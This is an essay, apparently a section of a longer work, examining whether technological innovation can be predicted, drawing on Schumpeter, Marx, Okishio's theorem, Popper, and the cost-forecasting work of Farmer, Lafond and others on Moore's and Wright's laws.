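Langlois (2002), in *Schumpeter and the Obsolescence of the Entrepreneur*, sets out Schumpeter's argument that routine innovation would have serious political consequences. Successful entrepreneurs bring new people and ideas into the business class and make it look legitimate. Salaried managers can run the same firms, but they think like employees and inspire nobody. The business class therefore "lives and dies with" the entrepreneur. Without entrepreneurs it becomes rich and politically defenceless, and intellectuals and officials will eventually take what it has. By then private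 and state bureaucracies are so similar that the change to socialism is fairly smooth. Schumpeter thus expected capitalism to end because of its economic success, whereas Marx expected its failures to end it.

Schumpeter was less sure that the entrepreneur was in decline than his 1942 book suggests. In 1947 he called the decline "only an impression", which historians would have to establish or refute. In a footnote he also observed that many would-be entrepreneurs no longer founded firms because they preferred to work inside existing corporations, which would explain some of the apparent decline.

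### A thesis older than the large laboratory

Many historians of technology explain this tension as a change of mind. In their account, the young Schumpeter admired bold founders of firms, but his view changed after he moved to America and saw the research departments of large corporations. If this were right, one could take the later view as his considered one.

Langlois shows that it is wrong by comparing the 1942 passage about calculation and the flash of genius with a passage from the 1934 English edition of Schumpeter's *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), the book that is supposed to represent the young Schumpeter. There he had already written that the entrepreneur matters less as more "things can be simply calculated", and made the comparison with the military commander. According to Schumpeter's preface, the English edition follows a German revision of 1926, about five years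 before he settled in the United States.

Langlois (2026) traces the thesis further back, to a 1920–21 essay on the prospects for socialism. In it, Schumpeter already expected managed science to take over invention and large enterprises to make applying inventions a business routine. Langlois suspects that the First World War and Schumpeter's time in a socialist-led Austrian government influenced him more than American corporations did.

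Burlamaqui (2025), in *Creative Destruction Meets Financial Instability*, calls the 1942 book a radical departure because Schumpeter gave up the idea that an economy returns to equilibrium after each burst of innovation. But Burlamaqui too finds the routinisation of innovation foreshadowed in the earlier book. So a change of mind over time doesn't explain the tension. Schumpeter wrote the 1932 essay, in which he says that better knowledge of the facts cannot make novelty predictable, between two editions of a book in which he says that better knowledge makes the entrepreneur less necessary.

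### Can both claims be true?

Both claims can be true of one product if different people are doing the predicting. In the 1947 article, the observer is someone like an economist, who tries to infer from existing facts what a firm will do. The specialists Schumpeter described in 1942 are predicting their own work. A team with a working prototype can say with some confidence what the firm will sell next year, while an economist outside the firm has no idea.

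However, this covers only the last part of the process, after the team has solved the hard problem. Before that, specialists may know exactly what they need to make and still be unable to make it predictably, as the researchers who chose zinc selenide for the blue LED found.

Schumpeter himself relied on a difference between periods, claiming that people could not calculate the results of an innovation in early capitalism but increasingly can in late capitalism. Langlois objects that this confuses two kinds of knowledge. One kind consists of conclusions deduced from stated premises, as in a chess problem, and faster calculation and better technique clearly help with that. The other kind comes from experience. Much of it is tacit, held as habits or skills that people could not write down, and there is always more of it that nobody has yet acquired. Schumpeter had this second kind in mind when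 he explained why entrepreneurs were needed, but he wrote as if all knowledge were of the first kind when he explained why they were becoming obsolete, which Langlois calls a possible "bait-and-switch".

In his 1942 book, Schumpeter wrote that until the end of the eighteenth century doctors did next to nothing to keep people with measles or smallpox away from others. Long experience had not taught them about infection, and they eventually learned about it from science. Langlois accepts the example but thinks Schumpeter generalised too far from cases like it. A doctor can learn from science how a disease spreads, but a manufacturer cannot learn from it what customers might want or which existing technologies would be worth combining. Langlois adds that corporate laboratories have produced many important ideas but only a few innovations.

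I find the distinction convincing, but it doesn't refute the thesis completely.

Schumpeter's argument requires only that calculation replace enough local knowledge to make entrepreneurs less important. Firms also collect local knowledge and use it in their calculations, as they do with market surveys. Schumpeter was right to leave it to historians to judge how far this has gone.

### Growth without development

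Guichardaz and Pénin (2021), in *Entrepreneurs “from within”?*, disagree with Langlois and deny that Schumpeter ever thought calculation could produce radical novelty. In the 1934 text, Schumpeter wrote that thorough preparation and a talent for logical analysis may even be "sources of failure" for an entrepreneur. On their reading, the routine innovation he described in 1942 is growth in the sense of his 1932 essay. Large firms improve things that already exist, such as coaches, but do not create radically new ones, such as the railway.

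Guichardaz and Pénin have some evidence for this. When Schumpeter listed the advantages of large firms, he wrote mostly about money and market power, and about improvements rather than radical innovations. He also associated fully developed late capitalism with a stationary state, though he denied that technological opportunities were running out. Guichardaz and Pénin infer that he expected steady improvement to continue and radical innovations to stop. They suggest that a planned economy could foresee such improvements, much as forecasters do with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip.

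This reading works better as a repair of Schumpeter's theory than as an account of what he meant. It would make him consistent, since the innovations that can't be foreseen and the ones that are becoming routine would be different innovations, but it fits his words poorly. In 1942 he wrote that it had become much easier to do things "outside the familiar routine", which is almost exactly how he defined a creative response five years later. And in 1947 he wrote that "figuring out" was replacing the ability to see new opportunities, which is the creative part of the entrepreneur's work.

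Their main criticism is that Schumpeter never explained novelty from within the economy. He complained that other economists attributed change to outside forces such as wars, harvests or population, and he wanted a theory in which the economy changes itself. Yet in his own theory change comes from the entrepreneur, whose motives and abilities also originate outside the economy. The entrepreneur wants to found a private kingdom, to conquer, or to enjoy creating something, and profit is secondary. Schumpeter thought that people differ in their aptitude for leadership as they differ in their ability to sing. By separating innovation from invention, he also avoided explaining where the ideas came from.

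This weakens his claim about prediction. A theory that leaves out the source of novelty cannot predict novelty, but a better theory might. Yagi (2008), in *Determinateness and Indeterminateness in Schumpeter’s Economic Sociology*, finds the same division in the first edition of the 1911 book, where Schumpeter treated the static parts of society as causally determined and the acts of leading individuals as undetermined. Schumpeter seems to have assumed this division from the start rather than discovered it.

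The economist Cristiano Antonelli, whom Guichardaz and Pénin discuss, thinks that Schumpeter did begin to close the gap in 1947. In Antonelli's reading, a firm responds creatively when its surroundings offer enough support, such as knowledge it can pick up from others, and otherwise merely adapts. Guichardaz and Pénin answer that Schumpeter's 1947 article still gives the decisive part to "one man or a few men". They are right about its emphasis, but Schumpeter also wrote that the frequency of creative responses in a group has something to do with the quality of the people available. If so, someone who knew where able people were going could make a modest forecast of how often creative responses would occur, without knowing what any of them would be. Schumpeter had ruled out this kind of aggregate forecast in 1932.

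### Economic models with known odds

Many economists now build theories in which the frequency of innovation can be forecast. Since about 1990 they have developed mathematical models of economic growth, usually called "neo-Schumpeterian", in which firms invest in research and successful innovations displace older products. Henrekson, Johansson and Karlsson (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be*, reviewed 714 neo-Schumpeterian articles from 1990 to 2020. They searched the texts for key terms and then examined how each article treated innovation and the entrepreneur.

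Throughout this literature, they found, the returns on innovation follow a probability distribution that everybody knows in advance. The firm's decision is then simple. If a project costs $c$ and has a probability $p$ of earning $V$, the firm should invest when

$$pV > c$$

If a project costs 1 million dollars and has a 1 in 8 chance of earning 10 million, its expected return is 1.25 million, so a firm that cares only about the average should go ahead. That decision takes arithmetic but no unusual judgement. Henrekson and colleagues conclude that the entrepreneur of Schumpeter's 1934 book has no role in such a model. They would prefer models that include what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody can state the odds.

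The word counts also suggest that the articles draw on the later Schumpeter. Almost all of them use the word "innovation", but only 31% use "entrepreneur". About 13% cite the 1942 book and 3% the 1934 one, but these citations are weak evidence because more than four-fifths of the articles cite neither. The assumption of known odds, which appears throughout the models, is much better evidence.

Known odds make the total number of innovations predictable, but not each individual innovation. In the example, a success still carries 3 bits of surprise. If 800 firms start independent projects with these odds, about 100 will succeed, usually between 80 and 120. An economist could forecast that number well without knowing which firms would innovate.

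The models also show that innovation can, without contradiction, be predictable in the aggregate and still disrupt existing firms. In them, new products keep destroying the profits of old ones, even though everybody knows how often this will happen. But the models can't show that real innovation works like this, because economists build them on the assumption that the odds are known. Henrekson and colleagues suspect that economists assume this for a technical reason: the models need an equilibrium, and nobody can define one without odds.

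They also consider the objection that an explanation of the whole economy may fairly ignore uncertainty about single innovations. They answer that governments want to know how to encourage innovation, and cannot learn what entrepreneurs need from a model that leaves entrepreneurs out. This is a good answer for policy advice but a weaker one for a forecaster, who may need only the total, provided that the odds for single innovations stay roughly the same. Schumpeter's 1932 essay gives a reason to doubt that they will, since a large enough innovation could change the odds for all the others.

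### Whether Schumpeter supports the paradox

Cao, Chen and Evans name Schumpeter as a predecessor and write that he did not believe capitalism could innovate "predictably and sustainably". If these are two separate claims, the one about predictability is wrong. Schumpeter expected innovation to become more predictable and thought this change had already begun. If he doubted that capitalism would last, it was partly because he expected its firms to make innovation predictable.

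The sentence is a fair summary if it is read as a single claim, that capitalism cannot do both at once. Predictable innovation would put the entrepreneur out of work, and capitalism would lose its political defences. Cao and colleagues can also cite Schumpeter in support of their view that institutions absorb innovation, since his large firm with its research staff is a clear example.

But they also need Schumpeter to have held that innovation stops being a source of novelty once institutions have absorbed it. Guichardaz and Pénin's reading supports this, because on it routine research brings improvement without leaps, but the plainer reading does not. Schumpeter wrote that entrepreneurs would lose their importance even if the economic process they had driven "went on unabated". New products would keep appearing and would be historically new, but specialists would have planned them and fewer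 people would find them surprising. He predicted that one class of people would lose social position, which could happen without any decline in the novelty of what firms produce.

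## Marx: competition makes technical change predictable in direction

In Schumpeter's theory, technical change depends on unusual people. Marx, writing about 75 years before *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, thought that the boldness of a firm's owner hardly matters, because competition forces every owner to look for cheaper ways of producing. If he was right, an economist can predict that methods will keep changing, and roughly in which direction, without predicting any particular invention.

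### Selling at tenpence

Marx held that the value of a commodity is the labour time producers need on average to make it, including the labour that went into its materials and tools. Workers spend part of the day producing value equal to their wage. The value they produce in the rest of the day is surplus value, from which profit comes. An employer can increase surplus value by lengthening the day (absolute surplus value) or by shortening the part of the day that covers the wage (relative surplus value).

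In *Capital Volume One*, Marx uses an example to explain why firms change their methods. The prices are in old British money, with twelve pence to the shilling. In a 12-hour day, a worker makes 12 articles. Each uses up sixpence of materials and tools, and the labour adds another sixpence, so the article sells for 12 pence. The wage is five shillings a day. One capitalist then finds a way to get 24 articles out of the same day. The day's labour still adds six shillings of value, but this is spread across twice as many articles, so each gains threepence instead of sixpence and is worth ninepence. The going price is still 12 pence, but to sell twice as many articles the capitalist has to undercut the others, and charges 10 pence.

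The table gives the results per worker per day. Marx did not work out the third row, but it follows from his figures.

| Situation | Articles | Price | Sales | Materials and tools | Wage | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method | 12 | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The first firm to use the new method | 24 | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival that keeps the old method and matches the price | 12 | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
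| Everyone uses the new method | 24 | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The first firm triples its surplus. A rival that has to match its price loses a shilling a day on every worker, and must adopt the method or close. When all the firms have adopted it, the price falls to ninepence, the extra penny on each article disappears, and every firm's surplus is back to one shilling a day per worker. The first firm can get ahead again only by finding another improvement.

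Few economists now accept the labour theory of value, but most of this argument doesn't depend on it. The employer pays 11 pence to make an article by the old method and 8½ pence by the new one. At any price in between, the innovator makes a profit and the others lose money. Marx needed his theory of value only to show that the price would settle at exactly 9 pence.

Employers as a class can still gain permanently if the cheaper article is one that workers live on. Suppose food and clothing become so cheap that a day's labour power costs three shillings instead of five. The worker then produces value equal to the wage in 6 hours instead of 10, and every employer's daily surplus per worker rises from one shilling to three. Marx pointed out that a manufacturer who cheapens shirts need not intend this result.

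### Which way, but not which machine

In his example, Marx supposes that a capitalist has found a way to double output, but he never says how. The argument would be the same for a new loom, a better glue or a different arrangement of the workbenches. Marx predicts that someone will keep finding such improvements and that other capitalists will have to copy them. He and Engels had already written in the *Communist Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie "cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production".

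Marx also expected technical change to favour machinery. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explains why in *Karl Marx on the Economic Role of Science* (1974). A worker's output by hand is limited by how fast two hands can move. Engineers can keep improving a machine indefinitely, so once machines do the work, raising productivity becomes almost routine. At first, machine building was itself still limited by handwork. Builders then began to make machines with other machines, using devices such as Henry Maudslay's slide rest, which holds the cutting tool in place of the hand.

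The prediction is conditional because, as Heinrich (2013) recalls in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, Marx held that a capitalist buys a machine only if it adds less to the cost of each product than it saves in wages. If a machine costs £100 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds 2.4 old pence to the cost of each piece. It is worth buying if it saves threepence in wages per piece, but not if it saves twopence. So Marx's mechanism implies that firms will mechanise sooner where wages are high, which can be tested, and that they may leave an effective machine unused where labour is cheap.

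A forecaster in 1985 could have used Marx's argument to predict that lamp makers would keep looking for cheaper ways to make light, but not to predict anything about gallium nitride.

### "Invention then becomes a business"

Marx discussed where machines come from most directly in his notebooks of 1857–58, published in the twentieth century as the *Grundrisse*. In their best-known passage, *The Fragment on Machines*, he wrote that once large industry is well developed and has "all the sciences" at its service, invention "becomes a business", and the prospect of applying science to production begins to guide what scientists do. This is close to the routine innovation that Schumpeter described in 1942.

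People who quote the line often leave out Marx's next point, that most machinery had not arisen in this way. He wrote that employers had first divided a craft into simple operations, which became more and more mechanical until a mechanism could take the worker's place. *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect* traces the idea to Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed calculating engines, and calls it a "labour theory of the machine", because the design of the machine copies an earlier division of labour.

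If machines arise this way, a forecaster can predict a little about what they will do. Rosenberg quotes Marx's example of needle-making. In Nuremberg one craftsman performed perhaps 20 operations in a row, while in England 20 workers each performed one. Someone walking through the English workshop could have listed these operations and guessed that machines would take them over one at a time. But Rosenberg stresses that in modern industry, where invention is a business, engineers analyse a process without regard to how human hands would carry it out, so the machine need not resemble the old job. On Marx's account, then, it gets harder to predict the next machine from existing work as invention becomes more systematic.

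Technical change might still be predictable from industry's needs if science simply supplied what industry demanded. Marx and Engels often sound as if they believed this. They trace Egyptian astronomy to the need to predict the Nile, and Engels wrote in a letter of 1895 that a technical need helps science forward "more than ten universities". Rosenberg agrees that Marx did not treat science as an independent cause of economic change, but he rejects the reading that demand explains everything. Capitalist incentives existed for centuries before manufacturers made much use of science, so incentives can't have been sufficient. Marx also observed that agriculture lagged behind industry partly because it depended on chemistry, geology and physiology, which matured much later than mechanics. Better harvests would have been profitable in 1750 too, but the prospect of profit did not produce the chemistry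 they required.

On Rosenberg's reading, Marx's theory predicts where people will search but not when they will succeed, which depends partly on how hard the problem is. By contrast, a theory in which need produced knowledge on demand would answer Popper, because anyone who could foresee the needs could foresee the science.

### The falling rate of profit

Marx thought that this process would eventually damage the system that drives it. Each firm's gain is temporary, as the example shows, and he also expected the average return on capital to decline. He called spending on machinery and materials constant capital, $c$, and spending on wages variable capital, $v$. With surplus value $s$, the rate of profit is

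$$p' = \frac{s}{c+v} = \frac{s/v}{c/v + 1}$$

In an example from *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels edited after Marx's death, wages and surplus value both stay at £100 while constant capital grows from £50 to £400, so the rate of profit falls from 66⅔% to 20%. Only living labour produces surplus value in this theory, so as machinery takes a larger share of the investment, the same surplus is divided by a larger total. Total profits can still grow, and in another of Marx's examples they rise by half while the rate of profit halves.

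The arithmetic holds $s/v$ fixed, which is its obvious weakness, since relative surplus value is a way of raising $s/v$. Marx saw this and replied in *Capital Vol. III Part III* that a higher $s/v$ can make up for fewer labourers only up to a limit. Two labourers working 12 hours a day cannot yield as much surplus as 24 who each give 2 hours, "even if they could live on air", because the two supply only 24 hours in all and the larger group supplies 48.

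In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a theorem that many economists think refutes Marx's claim that the rate of profit tends to fall. The theorem assumes that real wages stay the same and that firms adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices. Under these assumptions, the general rate of profit cannot be lower than before once competition has equalised profit rates again.

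A one-crop economy shows why. Let growing a tonne of corn use up $a$ tonnes of seed and $w$ tonnes of wages, so that

$$r = \frac{1-(a+w)}{a+w}$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $w = 0.3$, the rate of profit is 25%. A new method needs more seed but far fewer workers, with $a = 0.6$ and $w = 0.1$. The ratio of seed, which stands in for machinery here, to wages rises from 5:3 to 6:1, as Marx expected. Yet the rate of profit also rises, to about 43%. It has to rise because farmers choose a new method only if it lowers $a + w$, and $r$ depends only on that sum. Marx's point about living on air is also correct. The highest possible rate of profit, reached when wages are zero, falls from 100% under the old method to 67% under the new one. But this lower maximum never forces the actual rate down, since farmers will refuse any method whose extra seed costs more than the labour it saves.

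Marxian economists have made three main replies:

- Real wages do not stay the same. If workers win some of the gains, the rate of profit can fall. This is true, but the cause is then the wage rise, and Marx wanted to derive the fall from mechanisation.
- Firms may not choose in the way the theorem assumes. Anwar Shaikh argued that a firm in a price war will install expensive equipment that lowers its running costs, even at the expense of its return on the whole investment, because otherwise a rival will undercut it. This fits Marx's remark that firms improve production "under penalty of ruin".
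- The theorem values a firm's inputs and its output at the same prices, but firms bought their equipment earlier and often at higher ones. Andrew Kliman and others argue that the return on the money actually spent can fall. Say that a machine cost £100, that the same machine now costs £50, and that it earns £15 a year. That is 30% for a new buyer and 15% for the original owner.

The third reply describes a real effect on owners of ageing equipment, but it seems less suited to proving a long-run decline. Firms write off old machines, and Marx listed the depreciation of existing capital among the factors that counteract the fall. Shaikh's reply is more promising, though under it, whether the return falls depends on how much the new equipment costs and how much it saves.

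The dispute also continues among Marxists. Reading Capital's *Chapter 13*, a commentary on Marx's text, notes that Heinrich rejects the law and that others have answered him. Whether the rate of profit rises or falls depends on what the inventions turn out to be like, since a run of cheap machines that save a lot of labour raises it and a run of costly ones might lower it. Marx's mechanism predicts that machines will come but not what they will cost or how well they will perform, so his theory alone can't forecast their effect on the rate of profit.

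### How much the "Fragment" can bear

Marx's notebooks of 1857–58 contain a second argument that technical change will destroy capitalism, and it has lately had more admirers than the one about the falling rate of profit. Marx wrote that as science and machinery come to produce most wealth, the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator". Capital keeps reducing labour time but still measures wealth by it. Eventually that measure fails, and "production based on exchange value breaks down".

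The Italian philosopher Antonio Negri called the *Grundrisse* the summit of Marx's revolutionary thought, and later writers have read a passage in it as an early forecast of the knowledge economy. They emphasize the phrase "general intellect", meaning the knowledge of a whole society. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, points out that the phrase occurs once, in private notes about fixed capital, the factory's system of machinery. He argues that every society has general knowledge, and that Marx thought machinery that could absorb it was new.

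Heinrich's deeper criticism is that Marx had not yet separated concrete labour, the particular work a person does, from abstract labour, the socially average labour that makes up value. A product's value includes the labour that went into the machines, so labour time can still measure value in a factory with hardly any workers. Even if it could not, Heinrich adds, Marx never explained why trouble with measuring value should make production break down. In *Capital*, Marx easily answers an old riddle that had earlier looked fatal: why capitalists, who seem to care only about exchange value, keep lowering the exchange value of their goods. They care about the surplus, and the same improvement cheapens the goods and enlarges the surplus.

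Heinrich also explains why Marx found such a weak argument convincing. A world economic crisis had begun in 1857, and Marx expected revolution to follow and feared he would finish his book too late. The crisis soon ended, and capitalism came out of it stronger.

Trott (2018), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’ as science fiction; or, reading the Grundrisse politically*, reads the passage as a political text as well as a contribution to economics, and the political reading may well be the better use for it. According to *On the origins of Marx’s general intellect*, Italian radicals applied the passage to the supposed neutrality of industrial science in the 1960s, to the ideology of work under state socialism in the 1970s and to the decline of mass production in the 1980s. A passage that suits each decade so well is inspiring but can't have predicted very much. The remark about invention as a business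 is better supported, because *Capital* drops the breakdown but keeps the idea that industry presses science into its service.

### Law, tendency or prophecy

Popper accused Marx of historicism in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He considered Marx a serious student of society who had gone wrong by turning to prophecy, expecting socialism to follow from the laws of capitalist development. The usual reply is that Marx described tendencies that other forces can hold back, not fixed outcomes.

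*Capital Vol. III* provides good evidence for the reply. Marx wrote there that the rate of profit does not fall "in an absolute form", and he promised a chapter on the reasons. *Capital Vol. III Part III* describes opposing forces that act at the same time, with crises as violent but temporary solutions. But in the chapter that calls the fall a tendency, Marx also wrote that the rate "must constantly fall" and presented this as a logical necessity, so his defenders cannot rely only on the passages that support the reply.

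Calling the law a tendency also makes it hard to test, because a fall in the rate of profit fits the law and a rise can be attributed to stronger counteracting forces. No figures could count against the law unless somebody says how strong those forces can be. Okishio's theorem at least shows that critics can test the reasoning behind the law, even when they can't test the tendency against the statistics.

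The claim about competition is much easier to defend because it is conditional, as Popper demanded. If private firms compete on price, and if machines cost less than the labour they replace, then firms will mechanise. Marx also named the conditions on which the trend depends. A cartel or a fall in wages should slow mechanisation, and a forecaster who sees either coming can revise the forecast. The charge of historicism therefore succeeds against the expected collapse and against the revolution that Marx expected from the crisis of 1857, but it largely fails against the mechanism of the tenpenny article.

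### Unpredictable, or just unprofitable?

Cao and colleagues cite *Capital* as a whole when they write that Marx did not believe capitalism could innovate "predictably and sustainably". They are right about "sustainably", but the book supports nearly the opposite of their claim about "predictably". Marx thought that anyone who understood competition could predict that innovation would continue and that it would favour machines over workers. He did not claim to know which machines, but he didn't present this ignorance as a discovery about capitalism or use it in his argument.

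The extra penny could give Cao and colleagues better support. The first firm earns it only because its method is unusual, and loses it when the method becomes standard. This resembles their finding about firms that bridge separate groups, where an advantage also disappears once its source becomes normal.

In Marx's example, though, the innovator's profit disappears while the doubled output remains and buyers keep the lower price. Innovation also continues, because losing the extra penny forces the firm to look for the next method. Marx's paradox is about who gains from new methods and for how long, and it would be the same if every capitalist had seen the method coming. Nobody would then have earned the extra penny, but all of them would still have had to change, because a firm that kept to the old method while the price fell to ninepence would have lost two shillings a day on each worker.

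## Forecasters: the rate can be predicted when the inventions cannot

Marx predicted that firms would keep finding cheaper methods, but not how fast their costs would fall. Forecasters have since tried to predict that rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast the costs of 53 technologies without predicting any inventions. They concede that forecasting innovation "might seem to be an oxymoron", because people usually think of innovation as unanticipated.

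Forecasters can predict the rate without predicting the inventions because an aggregate forecast and a forecast of specific inventions describe the same events at different levels, and each level has its own surprise. Using prices up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. Anyone who accepted this was 95% sure the price would fall, so a lower price would carry only 0.07 bits of surprise. But suppose the price fell because of a new cell design that the same person had given a 1 in 1,024 chance, assuming panels got cheaper. The design would add another 10 bits. Even a very good aggregate forecast doesn't limit how surprising the inventions can be.

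This is the strongest argument that change can be both predictable and full of new things. It shows only that the two are compatible, though. Whether anyone can predict the aggregates has to be tested against data.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, but researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

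$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the cost at the start and $\mu$, the drift, is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. The drift differs greatly between products. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors fell in cost by about 39% a year, solar panels by about 10% and milk by 2%. The price of coal has had no long-term trend in 150 years, and electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. So Moore's law holds for only some technologies.

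Wright's law, which goes back to a study of aeroplane manufacture in 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time. Each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units ever made, lowers the unit cost by a fixed share. If $x$ is cumulative production, then

$$p = p_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{\omega}$$

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate $\omega$ at −0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling therefore cuts the cost by 23%, since $2^{-0.38}$ is about 0.77.

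The two laws are hard to tell apart because Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with $\mu = \omega r$, if cumulative production grows at a steady rate $r$. For solar panels $r$ was 0.318, which gives a drift of −0.121, the same as the measured drift. When Lafond and colleagues tried both laws on 51 technologies, Wright's did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has.

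The difference matters more to a government considering a subsidy. Under Wright's law, extra production should bring the cost down, provided that experience causes the fall. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law will also start to matter to forecasters once growth slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. For 2050 they forecast solar electricity at about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and 12 to 15 dollars under Wright's. They regard the choice as an open question.

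Forecasters who prefer Wright's law also need to predict production, which means predicting how the technology will spread. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting the S-shaped curve of that spread and develops a Bayesian method that draws on how earlier technologies spread.

### A random walk with a drift

A line through past costs gives one number for each future year, but a planner also needs to know how far off the number could be. Farmer and Lafond answer this by treating the logarithm of cost, $y$, as a random walk. Every year it moves by the drift plus a random shock:

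$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_t, \qquad n_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

In this model shocks do not wear off. If a shortage raises the cost this year, every later cost starts from the higher level.

The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it for $h$ years. Two things can then go wrong. The $h$ future shocks accumulate, and their variances add up to $hs^2$. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with variance $s^2/m$, and extending it over $h$ years multiplies the error by $h$ and its variance by $h^2$. Together,

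$$\text{Var(error)} \approx s^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

Suppose a product's log cost has a drift of −0.1 per year and yearly shocks of typical size $s = 0.1$, and a forecaster uses 10 yearly changes to predict its cost 10 years ahead. The expected change in log cost is −1, so the median forecast is $e^{-1}$, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is $0.01 \times (10 + 10) = 0.2$, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. One standard deviation either way gives a range from $e^{-1.45}$ to $e^{-0.55}$, or 24% to 58% of today's cost.

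The outcome should fall in this range about two times in three. The forecaster can therefore be confident that the product will become much cheaper, but cannot tell whether it will cost a quarter of today's price or more than half. In this example, half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the drift. With 40 years of data instead of 10, the range would narrow to between 26% and 52% of today's price. The other half of the variance comes from future shocks, so more historical data would not reduce it.

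### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past year using only the data available then. For every technology and every possible starting year, they used the five most recent yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlated shocks, meaning that one bad year tends to follow another. They added a parameter for this correlation, and setting it to 0.63 made the model fit the data. In the example above, the correction widens the range to between 20% and 67% of today's cost.

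They chose 0.63 to match the errors, so matching their overall size proves little. It is more impressive that one number fitted all twenty horizons, because it could easily have failed to. At the longest horizons, costs fell a little more slowly than the model predicted. For forecasts up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance.

The method has held up reasonably well in practice. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer, renewable energy costs have mostly stayed within the 95% ranges that such models forecast. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025), a chapter for a Santa Fe Institute book on the economy as a complex system, reviews a decade of this work.

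The newest forecasts treat the parts of a cost separately. Baumgärtner and Farmer collected cost data for solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68, and separated the main piece of equipment from a project's other costs before it produces electricity, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990. For wind, the turbine has become about 4% cheaper each year, while the other costs have not fallen. They suggest that turbines got cheaper per unit of power largely by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install.

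Suppose a wind farm costs 100, half of it for turbines that get 4% cheaper a year and half for work whose cost never changes. At first the total falls by 2% a year. A forecaster who extended that rate for 25 years would predict a cost of 60, but the actual cost would be 68, and it could never fall below 50. Baumgärtner and Farmer accordingly forecast that wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour while solar continues to get cheaper. Wind power cost less than a tenth as much as solar in 1980, and they expect it to cost about five times as much in 2050.

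This is still an aggregate forecast, since it mentions no new turbine or solar cell. An engineer who found an easy way to erect large turbines would prove it wrong.

### Jumps underneath the trend

Progress can be uneven in detail even when cost follows a smooth trend. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached each year. They counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of the 63 episodes of substantial advance they found, 49 were over within a single year.

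They then tried to predict the years in which such advances would come for 204 capabilities. A simple model used only the past behaviour of the best products. A richer one added twenty measures of the wider market, such as how many manufacturers competed and how the range of products was changing. The richer model did worse than the simple one in 15 of 19 test years. When it gave an advance a chance of between 30% and 40%, the advance came only 10% of the time. So the timing of a jump in one capability can be hard to predict even when the forecaster knows the industry in detail.

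Yin and Wang (2026) raise a more serious difficulty in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They examined 6.8 million attempts to beat a record in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI benchmarks and Formula 1 racing, and found that records came in bursts. The longer a field had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. This makes the near future somewhat predictable, but the bursts make the distant future harder to predict.

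If a forecaster expects 100 records and they arrive independently, the standard deviation of the count is at most 10. But Yin and Wang found that the standard deviation grows roughly in proportion to the expected number, so waiting for more records does not reduce the uncertainty relative to that number. They conclude that record-breaking violates "the self-averaging assumptions behind standard forecasting".

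That conclusion is an objection to trusting a total just because it is a total. It is a weaker objection to Farmer and Lafond, who give wide ranges because they let errors accumulate. Yin and Wang also count records per attempt, whereas a cost curve measures how much the product improved per year, and a few large improvements can lower a cost as much as many small ones.

One of their results even supports the forecasters. In some programming contests, the organisers hid the leading solutions for the first two days and then revealed them. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones over the same length of time. Someone who knew the contest rules could therefore have predicted a faster rate of improvement without knowing what the winning program would be.

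### The chance of something never seen before

Costs and records measure how good known kinds of thing have become. It is also possible to estimate how often an entirely new kind will turn up. The standard method is Good–Turing estimation, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. If an observer has seen $N$ items, and $n_1$ of their types have occurred exactly once, then

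$$P(\text{next item is of an unseen type}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

If a clerk sorts 1,000 lamp patents by the material that gives off the light and finds 150 materials that each appear in only one patent, the chance that the next patent will use a material not found in the first 1,000 is about 150 in 1,000, or 15%.

The formula can be explained by imagining one patent removed from the pile. Its material would be new to someone who had seen only the other 999 if it occurs in none of them, which is true of 150 of the 1,000 patents. If the next patent resembles the ones already in the pile, its chance of being new should also be about 15%.

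This answers part of Kauffman's objection that nobody can give odds for possibilities that nobody can list. A forecaster in the 1980s who gave a 10% chance that the blue LED would be made from "something else" could have based such a figure on the record of earlier surprises. The arrival of some new material would carry 2.7 bits of surprise for the clerk.

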